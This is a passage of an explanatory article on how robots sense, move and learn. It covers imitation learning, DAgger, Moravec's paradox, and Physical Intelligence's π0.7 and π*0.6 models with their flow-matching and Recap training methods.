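# What robots can do, how they learn from data, and what they add to the risks of AI

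## How robots sense, move and learn

A robot is a machine that measures its surroundings with sensors, computes what to do next, and acts on the physical world with motors. Robots include welding arms in car factories, machines that sort parcels, driverless cars, drones, and humanoids, which have two arms, two legs and roughly human proportions. Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed, and they are very precise as long as every part arrives in the same place. In places like kitchens and streets, the positions of objects vary, so researchers increasingly rely on a policy, which is a program, usually a neural network, trained on data to turn what the robot senses into its next movement.

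Picking up a cup involves most of the difficulties. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), the roboticist Hans Moravec sketched a program for a wheeled robot that would go down a hall, enter the third door, find a cup and bring it back. The grasp takes up a single line of the sketch, but much of the work in robotics since then has gone into grasping.

### One grasp, step by step

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with a cup on it. One camera looks down on the whole table and another sits on the wrist. Sensors called encoders measure the angle of each joint. The policy uses the images and joint angles to choose an action, for example a target angle for every joint a fraction of a second later. Controllers close to the joints convert those targets into electric currents, the motors turn, and the arm moves a few millimetres. The sensors take readings again and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this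 closed-loop control, because the result of each movement affects the choice of the next one.

Sensing becomes harder when a robot touches an object. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a robot lifting a glass vial. The camera guides the approach, but the hand can block the view of the contact just when the robot needs it, and clear glass often leaves holes in a depth camera's image. Touch sensors in the fingertips can provide the missing information. The current in the motors can also help to some extent, although it is affected by friction and gravity as well as the grip.

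The robot's motors press its fingers against the cup, and friction holds the cup up. With a two-fingered gripper, the cup stays up only if 2μN is at least its weight, where N is the force from each finger and μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and cup. An empty 300-gram cup weighs about 3 newtons, so if μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with about 3 newtons. Adding 300 grams of water doubles the force needed. A policy that has only lifted empty cups may therefore drop a full one, and always squeezing hard is no solution because it will crush a paper cup.

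A machine's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. A loose object has six (it can shift along three directions and turn about three axes), so an arm generally needs at least six joints to bring its gripper to any position and angle within reach. Many arms have a seventh joint, which lets the elbow swing out of the way while the hand stays still. A simple gripper with two parallel fingers adds one more degree of freedom, for opening and closing. A hand with separately driven fingers can add about twenty, enough to roll a pen between the fingertips. Such a hand is harder to control, and *Physical AI* points out that its small finger motors work close to their force limits.

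Robots have to do all this quickly. A hand moving at half a metre per second covers a centimetre in 20 milliseconds, which can be enough to make it knock a cup over instead of gripping the handle. Force can also build up between a finger and a hard surface before a large neural network has finished processing its next image. Robots therefore split the work by speed. The policy picks the movement, a faster local controller tracks it, and the motor electronics regulate current faster still. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built simulated arm tasks for studying robot learning. The tasks run at 50 steps a second with seven numbers in each action, which makes 350 numbers for every second of movement.

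### Learning by imitation

Nobody can write down the right 350 numbers a second for every cup and every table, but a person can show the robot how to move. In teleoperation, someone steers the robot remotely while the computer records the sensor measurements and the person's chosen movements. Such a recording is called a demonstration, and training a policy to reproduce the movements in demonstrations is called imitation learning. The simplest form is behavioural cloning, which Park and Levine describe as the main basis of large-scale robot control today.

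The training goal fits on one line. Given N recorded pairs of an observation oᵢ and the demonstrated action aᵢ, find the policy π that makes this loss as small as possible:

L(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

The double bars denote the distance between the predicted action and the demonstrated one. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the average.

Training a policy to minimize squared distance can fail when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators took the cup by the handle and half by the rim, the prediction with the lowest loss lies somewhere in between, where there may be nothing to hold. Most current policies avoid this by learning a distribution of good actions and sampling one, using the same kinds of methods as image generators (diffusion and flow matching).

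### Why small errors grow

A policy with a low loss on the demonstrations can still grasp badly. The loss measures errors in situations that the demonstrator reached, but when the policy controls the robot, its own errors affect which situations it reaches next. If the arm drifts a centimetre off course, the camera image differs slightly from any in the training data, so the next prediction is a bit worse and the arm drifts further.

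In the classic analysis of this problem, T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in a situation of the kind the demonstrations contain. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. In the worst case, one wrong action takes the robot into a situation the demonstrations never covered, and every later step goes wrong too. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and can spoil up to T steps, so the expected extra penalty can grow with εT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some tasks do show this quadratic growth, so it is not just the result of a loose proof.

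Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), changes where the training data come from:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy run, mistakes included, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the new pairs to the old data, retrain, and repeat.

The policy now trains on its own mistakes and on how to recover from them. If ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, the extra penalty is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately. For a ten-second task at 50 steps a second, T is 500. If ε is 0.001, the first bound on the extra penalty is 250, half the maximum for the whole task, and the second is 0.5u.

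The method's advantage depends on the size of u. If the gripper nudges the cup sideways, an expert can recover within a few steps, so u stays small. But if the cup breaks, even an expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. Ross and colleagues showed that the method beat earlier approaches on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., where mistakes do no physical damage.

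The classic bound assumes that a policy can match the expert's action exactly most of the time. This makes sense for pressing a button but very little sense for setting a joint angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that on some tasks with continuous actions, the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves, provided the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. More varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and more complex policies can too. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), however, questions how much of DAgger's practical success has to do with task length, because experiments seldom separate the effect of expert correction from that of the loss function.

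One of those more complex policies, now standard, outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, instead of one action at a time. The robot carries out much or all of the chunk before using a new observation. In simulation, Park and Levine found that policies choosing a single action per step failed almost completely on two tasks that policies with chunks of 25 actions could do. The researchers generated fresh training data without limit, so a shortage of demonstrations cannot explain the failure.

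The usual explanation for why chunks of actions help is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to accumulate. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make a good case that memory matters more. People who give demonstrations remember what they have just done, while most policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. Someone who pauses before closing the gripper knows how long the pause has lasted, but a policy can't tell this from a single frame of a motionless hand, so it can get stuck there if it decides afresh from every frame. When Zeng and colleagues gave policies a long enough history, chunks stopped helping and the policies that reacted at every step did best. Reacting at every step would let robots respond sooner when something slips. Robots today run chunks of up to half a second or a second, and a dropped cup falls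 more than a metre in half a second.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning replaces the recording with a score. At every step the robot is in some state (the position of the arm, the place of the cup), the policy chooses an action, the state changes, and a rule written by the designer gives a reward, which is just a number. For the cup it might be 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 at all other times. The sum of rewards over an attempt is the return, usually with later rewards counting for less:

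return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on, and the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The return varies by chance from one attempt to the next, so the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over many attempts. The robot tries different actions, and training makes those that led to higher returns more likely.

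Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator and can in principle end up better than any. It also trains the policy on the situations the policy itself gets into, which is where plain imitation goes wrong. But an arm that starts with random movements will almost never put a cup on a shelf, and if every attempt scores 0, it has nothing to learn from. Designers can add smaller rewards along the way. *Physical AI* describes rewarding a humanoid at each step for staying close to a recorded human movement. Trial and error can also break things, so a lot of it takes place in simulation. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, makes the practical case for imitation on these grounds, since it requires no reward design and reduces risky exploration. Many teams now use imitation first and then reinforcement learning.

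### Moravec's paradox and the missing data

Computers beat the best human chess players long before robots could reliably wash dishes. The best-known description of this pattern comes from a 1988 book by Moravec, who wrote that machines could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Others named the pattern Moravec's paradox.

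Moravec had already offered an explanation in his 1984 essay. Evolution has worked on seeing and moving for a billion years, he wrote, while deep thinking is "little more than a parlor trick" a few thousand years old. People find the old skills easy because large parts of the nervous system perform them efficiently and without our awareness. Moravec had seen how hard these skills are for a machine when he worked with the Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels that computed for about 15 minutes before each metre of travel and took some five hours to cross a large room. He estimated that a computer a million times more powerful than the medium-sized machines of the day could match the whole brain, and expected one in about twenty years. Ordinary graphics processors passed that mark long ago, but robots stayed clumsy, so computing power cannot have been the only thing missing.

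In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot policies, instead attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. Language models learned from text that people had already written for one another, but nobody posts instructions for how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and no one could put it into words anyway. Video shows the pan and the arm but not the forces or motor commands. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings.

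Some experimental evidence supports this account. Physical Intelligence tested its existing robot model on everyday challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. It first trained the model a little further on each task, mostly with under nine hours of new data per task. The robots completed the whole task in 52% of trials on average. A model that understood images and text but had no earlier training on robot data never completed a task after the same further training. The company was testing its own product, but the comparison still suggests that general knowledge of the world is not enough.

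Moravec's paradox has a weaker record as a forecast of what will stay difficult. The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested it properly. According to the essay, researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, and the tasks that remain are bound to look like a paradox. Recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of what computers could not do, until they became good at it within a year or two around 2012. Holson expected the household challenges to remain unsolved for years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

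Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that current humanoids will not become skilful with their hands, however much money goes into training them. Much of his concern is about touch, since the human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light contact (Fortune, 2025). Holson's challenges do not settle the question, because the robots that met them had simple grippers and needed much less than human dexterity. They do show how much a robot can do with a simple gripper once the training data exist.

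### Twenty steps in a row

Useful jobs consist of many grasps. If a robot completes each step with probability p, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it completes a job of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 20-step job about 82% of the time. At 90% per step, which would look fine in a short video, it completes the job about 12% of the time. To complete 95% of such jobs, it needs a success rate of about 99.7% per step. The same arithmetic applied to Moravec's Cart, because a typical journey took about twenty moves and every one had to be accurate.

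Real steps are not independent, and recovering from failures can greatly improve the result. If a robot detects a failed grasp and tries once more, with the same 90% chance, it gets through that step 99% of the time, and its chance of finishing the 20-step job rises from 12% to 82%. This only works if the first failure did no lasting damage. Companies also have people help robots recover. The parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, drop a package a few times an hour, and a human operator helps out.

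A success rate means little without the rule for what counts as success. In Physical Intelligence's tests, the robots got through 72% of the average task but finished only 52% of tasks, and either figure could be reported as the main result. In a benchmark called *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), policies had to pick up an object by a particular part, as a robot would need to do with a cup of hot coffee. Their success rate roughly doubled when picking it up by any part counted.

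Any account of what robots can do at the end of 2026 must therefore specify the task, the place and the rules. What they can do also matters for the risks of AI. Software can already affect the physical world by persuading or paying people and by controlling machines on a network, so the question is how much more harm becomes possible, or more likely, when an AI system can also use hands, legs and wheels.

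## How π0.7 learns from demonstrations

For the household challenges, Physical Intelligence had to train its model a little further on each task. Its later model π0.7, introduced in April 2026, does tasks of similar difficulty without this extra training. It also does some tasks for which the company never set out to record demonstrations. π0.7 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a model that understands images and text and that its developers extended to output robot movements. It learns mostly by imitation.

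### From RT-2 to π0.7

Google coined the term in July 2023 for a model called RT-2. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes its development. Workers teleoperated 13 robots in three test kitchens over 17 months and recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations. Google then trained a vision-language model to write movements as text. Given a camera image and an instruction, RT-2 produced a short string of numbers for the gripper's next position, angle and opening. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated. When researchers typed "move coke can to Taylor Swift", the robot carried the can to a photograph of the singer. She appeared in none of the robot data, but the model had learned about her from the web.

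Five roboticists left Google to co-found Physical Intelligence, which introduced its first model, π0, in October 2024. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) replaced the strings of numbers with smooth movements at up to 50 steps a second, fast enough to fold laundry. The team trained the model on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Their own recordings covered 68 tasks on seven kinds of robot, and a public dataset added recordings from 22 robots.

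The next step was to make a policy work outside the lab. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) had only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as different robots and the web. The resulting policy cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. It first predicted the next step in words ("pick up the plate") and then the movements for that step, and π0.7 uses the same two stages.

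### Inside the model

Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, the technical paper on the model, describe two connected networks with about 5 billion parameters in total. The larger one, with 4 billion, is Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. The smaller one, called the action expert, has 860 million parameters and produces the movements. One cycle works like this:

1. The robot sends images from up to four cameras, with up to six frames of recent history from each, one second apart. It also sends its joint positions.
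2. The larger network turns the images, the joint positions and a written prompt into long lists of numbers that represent the scene and the task.
3. The action expert starts with random numbers for the next 50 steps and refines them, in five rounds, into an action chunk of 50 movements. In every round it draws on the larger network's output.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements while the computer prepares the next chunk.

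Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second, and the robot uses between a third and a half of it. On a single data-centre chip, computing a chunk takes 38 milliseconds in the minimal set-up and up to 127 with the history frames and all the optional images. The arm keeps moving in the meantime, so the researchers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training. This taught the policy to join each new chunk smoothly to the movement already in progress.

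The two networks also train differently. Corrections to the action expert don't change the larger network, which instead learns to predict a compressed, text-like code for the same movements. This makes the larger network's training more stable, but it is uncertain how much the codes contribute. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 policies at the Toyota Research Institute to find out which parts of such training methods matter. Training on these codes brought no significant benefit and made policies worse at unfamiliar tasks. The team had about 4,000 hours of robot and human recordings, and they think the codes could still help if the robot dataset were much larger.

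### Turning noise into a movement

The π models use flow matching to avoid averaging between different ways of grasping a cup. During training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk A, draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The network v receives the mixture, τ, the observation o and the prompt c, and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the movement. Training minimizes the average of

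‖v(A_τ, τ, o, c) − (A − ε)‖²

To produce a new movement, the robot's computer starts from fresh noise at τ = 0 and repeatedly takes a step of size δ in the predicted direction:

A_(τ+δ) = A_τ + δ · v(A_τ, τ, o, c)

π0 took ten steps of 0.1, and π0.7 takes five. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their stepping rule only works with A − ε, which is how Lin and colleagues write it.)

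A small example shows why flow matching avoids the same averaging even though its loss is still a squared distance. Suppose a single number represents the whole movement, where +1 takes the gripper to the handle and −1 takes it to the rim. The demonstrations are split evenly between the two. An ordinary policy trained on squared distance would output their average, 0, and the gripper would close on nothing. The table shows a perfectly trained flow-matching network taking five steps from a random start of 0.50.

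| Step | τ | Value before | Chance that the demonstration was a handle grasp | Predicted direction | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 50% | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 56% | −0.34 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 68% | +0.04 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 93% | +1.29 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.60 | over 99.9% | +2.02 | 1.00 |

At the first step the value is pure noise and carries no information about the grasp, so the prediction points towards the average, 0. By the fourth step, at τ = 0.6, the value is 0.34, which is more likely to have come from a handle grasp. That would take noise of about −0.65, which is common, whereas a rim grasp would take noise of about 2.35, which is rare. The prediction therefore moves towards the handle, and the last step reaches it. A start of −0.50 gives the mirror image and ends at the rim. The random start determines which of the demonstrated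 grasps the policy produces, and the policy never ends at the useless point between them.

A real chunk is much bigger. A robot with two six-joint arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per step, or 700 for a 50-step chunk. The action expert moves all 700 together, so both arms follow the same plan.

### Learning from poor demonstrations

The training data for π0.7 come from one-armed and two-armed robots, fixed to a table or on wheels, in laboratories and real homes. Ai and colleagues added public robot datasets, questions and answers about images from the web, and some video of people. They also kept material that other teams usually filter out: clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts, and recordings from tests of earlier models.

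A policy that simply imitated all of this would imitate the failures too, so the researchers lengthen the prompt with notes on the recording. In one of their examples, the prompt gives the task (peel vegetables) and the current step (pick up the peeler), followed by the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake during that stretch. People supply the quality scores and mark the mistakes.

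If 70% of the recorded grasps in some situation are clumsy, a policy that learns the distribution of recorded actions without notes will be clumsy about 70% of the time. With notes, it learns separate distributions for clumsy and good episodes, that is, p(action | observation, notes) instead of p(action | observation). The user can then fill in the notes to request a good grasp. Physical Intelligence always requests quality 5 and no mistakes, and asks for a speed that only the fastest 15% of recorded episodes reached.

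Poor recordings are useful because they contain many of the off-course situations that clean demonstrations leave out. Black and colleagues had argued that clean data alone cannot teach a robot to recover from such situations. They trained π0 on mixed data first, then on the best data for each difficult task. With notes, π0.7 can learn from poor and clean recordings at the same time.

Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human demonstrations by speed and quality, then made four training sets from the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80%, and all of them. On each set they trained one model with notes and one without. The models with notes kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell. Without notes, adding the weaker demonstrations could make the model worse. This is good evidence that the notes work, at least for laundry. However,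 someone has to grade the recordings, and a high score can reflect luck as well as skill. If an episode scored 5 because the shirt happened to fall well, asking the model for a 5 won't reproduce that luck.

Some details are hard to put into words, such as how to hold the handle when opening a fridge door. The prompt can therefore include subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see a few seconds later or at the end of the step. At run time, a separate 14-billion-parameter model generates these images in 1.25 seconds on four data-centre chips, while the robot keeps moving. Predicting a movement is much easier with a picture of its result, so the researchers included subgoal images in only a quarter of the training examples. They also left out all the notes in 15% of cases, so that the model can work with an incomplete prompt.

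The study from the Toyota Research Institute supports training on a broad mixture of data. Lin and colleagues compared policies over 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. Image-and-text data from the web and recordings from other robots each made policies better at unfamiliar tasks and at following instructions, but neither had a significant effect on performance at tasks the policies had trained on. Recordings from other robots helped most when the policy trained on them early, before it specialized in the robot it would control.

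### One model against the specialists

The first experiments with π0.7 tested it on tasks from its training data. Earlier general models had usually performed worse than versions tuned for a single task. Physical Intelligence had used reinforcement learning on an earlier model to build such specialists for making espresso, assembling boxes and two kinds of laundry. To succeed at the espresso task, the robot had to dispense and tamp the coffee, lock the filter holder into the machine, make a double espresso, put the cup on its saucer and move it to the right.

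Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 was about as reliable as the specialist in each of the four tasks. It also succeeded more times per hour in box assembly and in the harder laundry task, which used button-up shirts. In six further tasks, including peeling vegetables and replacing a bin bag, it scored nearly as well as specialists that the company had tuned on demonstrations. Scores for those six tasks are shares of points earned, so a robot gets some credit for peeling half a cucumber.

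π0.7 did not reach this level by imitating people alone, because its training data included recordings of the reinforcement-learning specialists at work. When the researchers removed all recordings of robots acting by themselves and trained again, the results fell in all four tasks. The experiment shows that one network can take over the skills of several specialists without losing much, which saves a company from maintaining a separate model for every job. The skills still had to come from somewhere, and some of them came from practice.

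### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

A robot's embodiment is its particular body, including its joints, sensors and hands. The company had recorded nearly all its laundry demonstrations on a pair of small, light arms. It then tested whether π0.7 could fold T-shirts with two UR5e arms, an industrial model that is longer and much heavier. The training data included this embodiment doing other tasks, such as putting a pouch into a backpack, but never folding.

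Every trial began with a shirt lying flat on the table. To succeed, the robot had to make three folds, each within five inches of the intended line, and get full marks for the final result. With subgoal images, π0.7 succeeded in 80% of trials and earned 85.6% of the points on average.

Ai and colleagues also gave the task to ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had an average of 375 hours of practice. All of them knew the small arms well, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. They made three attempts each, without a warm-up, succeeding 80.6% of the time and earning 90.9% of the points. (Thirty equally weighted attempts cannot give exactly 80.6%, so the team must have counted slightly differently.) With thirty attempts, the margin of error is around 14 percentage points either way, so the true success rates of the operators and π0.7 could differ noticeably. The operators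 would probably also have improved with an hour's practice. Still, the comparison shows that π0.7 folded shirts on this robot roughly as well as skilled people did on their first tries.

When operators fold shirts with the small arms, they often tilt the gripper to pin the fabric against the table. π0.7 instead reached straight down with the UR5e, which suits that robot's longer arms. It cannot have copied this from the folding demonstrations. It may have learned the motion from other UR5e tasks, but then it still combined a way of reaching learned on one robot with shirt folding learned on another. This could let a company record demonstrations on cheap arms that are easy to steer and use the skill on industrial ones.

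### The air fryer and what counts as new

Physical Intelligence claims that π0.7 shows early signs of compositional generalisation, which means solving a new task by combining skills learned in other tasks. For example, a person who has never used an air fryer can still open its drawer and drop in a potato.

The robot must first follow the instruction it receives, not simply repeat what it usually does in a similar scene. To test this, Ai and colleagues put 12 objects on a table and asked for rubbish to go into the tub and dishes into the bin, the opposite of what the training data always showed. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. It could also move food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on moving it from the fridge to the microwave, but it needed the subgoal images to do this.

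Loading an air fryer was a harder test. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the post that announced the model, describes three stages. Told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. Next, a person coached it one step at a time: grasp the handle, open the drawer, pick up the potato, put it in, close the drawer. It did much better. Finally, the company used the instructions from several coached runs to train a high-level policy, a version of the model that looks at the scene and chooses the next instruction. The robot could then load the air fryer without a coach. On five tasks that the researchers taught this way, it did about as well alone as with a coach, and nobody had to record new movements.

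However, the coach did much of the planning. The coach decided that the drawer had to open before the potato went in, and the high-level policy learned that order from the coach's words. π0.7 supplied the movement for each step, on an appliance that hardly appeared in its data. This is useful because talking a robot through a job is much easier than steering its arms. But it is evidence that the model can generalise in single steps, and only weak evidence that it can plan a new task. π0.7 did some short tasks without a coach. It pressed down the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker and wiped a pair of headphones, although the company had collected no robot data for any of these tasks.

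It is also hard to establish that the task was new. After a long search of its training data, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings with an air fryer. In one, a robot pushed the basket in, and in the other, it put the basket on the counter. The company also found a clip in DROID, a public dataset, and described all of this material as quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes that description. In the DROID clip, an arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside, which is most of the test task with a bottle in place of the sweet potato.

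Ai and colleagues concede that, with so much data, it is hard to determine which tasks are truly unseen. They reply that compositional generalisation consists of remixing familiar skills, and that users benefit whether or not a task is new. This is a fair answer for the air fryer, but it is less helpful for predicting whether the robot will cope with a different appliance. If success depends on a close match somewhere in the training data, the robot will manage some new tasks and fail at others, and no one can foresee which.

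In one experiment, the researchers trained one model without the 20% of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The model without the most varied data did much worse on short unseen tasks. Varied data clearly helps, but the most varied recordings are also the most likely to include something close to the test, so the benefit could come from the variety itself or from those close matches. A cleaner experiment would be to delete every recording of an air fryer, retrain the model and repeat the test.

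Lin and colleagues came closer to that in simulation, with a smaller dataset whose contents they knew. They tested eight tasks that required skills absent from the training data, some of which combined familiar actions in new ways. The objects and surroundings were familiar. Their best policy succeeded in 72.6% of trials, much more often than a policy trained only on recordings from the robot being tested. So some recombination seems to happen, at least with familiar objects.

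According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. At a 70% success rate, a robot would complete three new tasks in a row about a third of the time.

### What outsiders can use

Anyone can download π0, because Physical Intelligence released its weights in February 2025. The company offers its newest models through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use them. It opened a test version of the API to customers from a waiting list in October 2026. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers upload recordings from their own robots, fine-tune a model on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, and run it over the internet. They then test the model on their robots and use its failures to decide what to record next.

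One early customer, Almond, builds a two-armed robot and wants it to assemble copies of itself. After four days of work with the API, the robot could smooth the rough edges of spacers used in its own body. In a closer collaboration with Physical Intelligence, the company Actor runs an autonomous wheel loader that fills a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah, with nobody in the cab. Physical Intelligence chose these examples, and they are not controlled trials, but they extend the method well beyond kitchens.

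Most of the robots in the announcement received their movements from the cloud, and some had network problems. An action chunk gives a robot a short series of movements, so it can keep moving when the connection lags.

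## How π*0.6 learns from practice

π0.7 got some of its skill at making espresso and folding laundry from recordings of specialist policies that had practised those jobs on real robots. The specialists were versions of π*0.6, which Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, the technical paper on the model, call the training method Recap. It starts from a vision-language-action model much like π0.7 and adds human corrections and reinforcement learning on the robot itself.

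### Why copying sets a ceiling

A policy that copied its demonstrations perfectly would be as fast and reliable as the people who gave them. Real policies do worse because their small errors accumulate. According to *π*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's post announcing the model, it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time with demonstrations alone, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

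Physical Intelligence's later paper *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) illustrates the ceiling on speed with a robot that had to plug in an Ethernet cable. Human teleoperators took a median of 2.9 seconds for the insertion. The policy trained on demonstrations took 4.6 seconds, and it often approached the port, backed off and tried again. After practice with a reward, the robot took 1.3 seconds, and half of its attempts were faster than any demonstration in the dataset.

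Human corrections can improve a robot's performance only so far. An expert can take over when the robot is about to drop something, and the policy then learns how to recover. But Amin and colleagues point out that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed.

### From attempts to labels

One round of Recap goes like this:

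1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by teleoperation when the robot makes a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, trains on the recordings to estimate how close each moment is to success.
3. The computer uses these estimates to label each recorded action as good or bad, and the policy trains on the actions together with their labels.

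The new policy collects the attempts for the next round. In every round, both networks start again from their pretrained versions and train on all the data for the task so far, which helps prevent them from drifting.

The value function is needed because the mistake that causes a failure often happens several seconds earlier. For example, if the robot picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at the wrong angle, it will struggle later to lock the holder into the machine. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which action was responsible.

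Amin and colleagues use a reward rₜ that works for almost any task. Every step costs 1 point, a successful end costs nothing, and a failed end costs a large penalty. The value of an observation is the expected sum of the rewards from that moment to the end of the attempt:

V(oₜ) = E[rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T]

If success is certain, the value is minus the number of steps left. If half the attempts from some position succeed after 200 steps and the other half fail immediately with a penalty of 1,000, the value is the average of −200 and −1,000, which is −600. To train the value function, the computer works out the actual sum for each recorded moment, and the network learns to predict it from the camera images and the instruction.

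The advantage of an action measures whether things went better or worse than the value function expected. It compares the value now with the value N steps later, and counts the rewards in between:

A(oₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ), with n = N

During practice, N is 50 steps, or one second. Unless the attempt ends within that second, the 50 rewards add up to −50, so the advantage is V(oₜ₊₅₀) − V(oₜ) − 50. The advantage is zero if one second of work brought the robot exactly one second closer to success. An action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the researchers usually set so that about 40% of the practice data passes. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they let only about 10% pass.

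The table works through an invented seven-second episode with the filter holder, in which a person rescues the robot. Values are in steps, and the threshold is 0.

| Second | What happens | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot reaches quickly for the holder | −400 | −330 | +20 | Positive |
| 2 | Robot grasps it at the wrong angle | −330 | −450 | −170 | Negative |
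| 3 | Robot carries it to the machine | −450 | −410 | −10 | Negative |
| 4 | Holder jams against the machine | −410 | −600 | −240 | Negative |
| 5 | Person takes over and backs out | −600 | −580 | −30 | Positive (correction) |
| 6 | Person turns the holder to the right angle | −580 | −80 | +450 | Positive (correction) |
| 7 | Robot takes over again and locks it in | −80 | 0 | +30 | Positive |

The bad grasp gets a negative label two seconds before the jam. This only works if the value function was trained on enough similar grasps to predict that they tend to end badly. In the fifth second, the formula gives a negative advantage, because backing out takes time and the holder is still at the wrong angle. Recap still gives this second a positive label, as it does for every human correction. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well. That assumption is generous,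 given what they write about inconsistent corrections.

### From labels to a better policy

The policy receives the label as a few extra words in its prompt, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It trains on both good and bad actions, and when the robot works on its own, the prompt contains the positive label. π0.7's quality notes work in a similar way, except that a person grades a whole episode, while in π*0.6 a network grades each moment.

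Bayes' rule shows why this improves the policy:

p(a | o, positive) = p(a | o) × p(positive | a, o) / p(positive | o)

Suppose 30% of recorded grasps are straight and 70% are angled, and 90% of the straight grasps and 20% of the angled ones are labeled positive. Then 27% of all grasps are straight and positive, and 14% are angled and positive. A policy asked for positive actions will grasp straight about 66% of the time (27/41), up from 30%, and further rounds can raise the share again.

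By the same formula, if nobody has ever recorded a straight grasp, its probability p(a | o) is zero and no label can raise it. The robot must first find the better action through random variation in its own movements, or a person must demonstrate it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore fairly naively, but say this works because the policy learned from demonstrations already takes reasonable actions.

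The researchers also tested two more conventional ways to improve the policy with the same practice data. Advantage-weighted regression gives good actions more weight and mostly ignores bad ones. Its policies succeeded reasonably often but were slower. PPO stayed stable only when the researchers kept its updates very small. Policies trained with either method made far fewer successful folds per hour than those trained with Recap.

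### Espresso, boxes and laundry

The main experiments compared π*0.6 before and after it practiced on the robot. Before practicing, it had already trained on demonstrations of the same task. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it rises with both speed and reliability.

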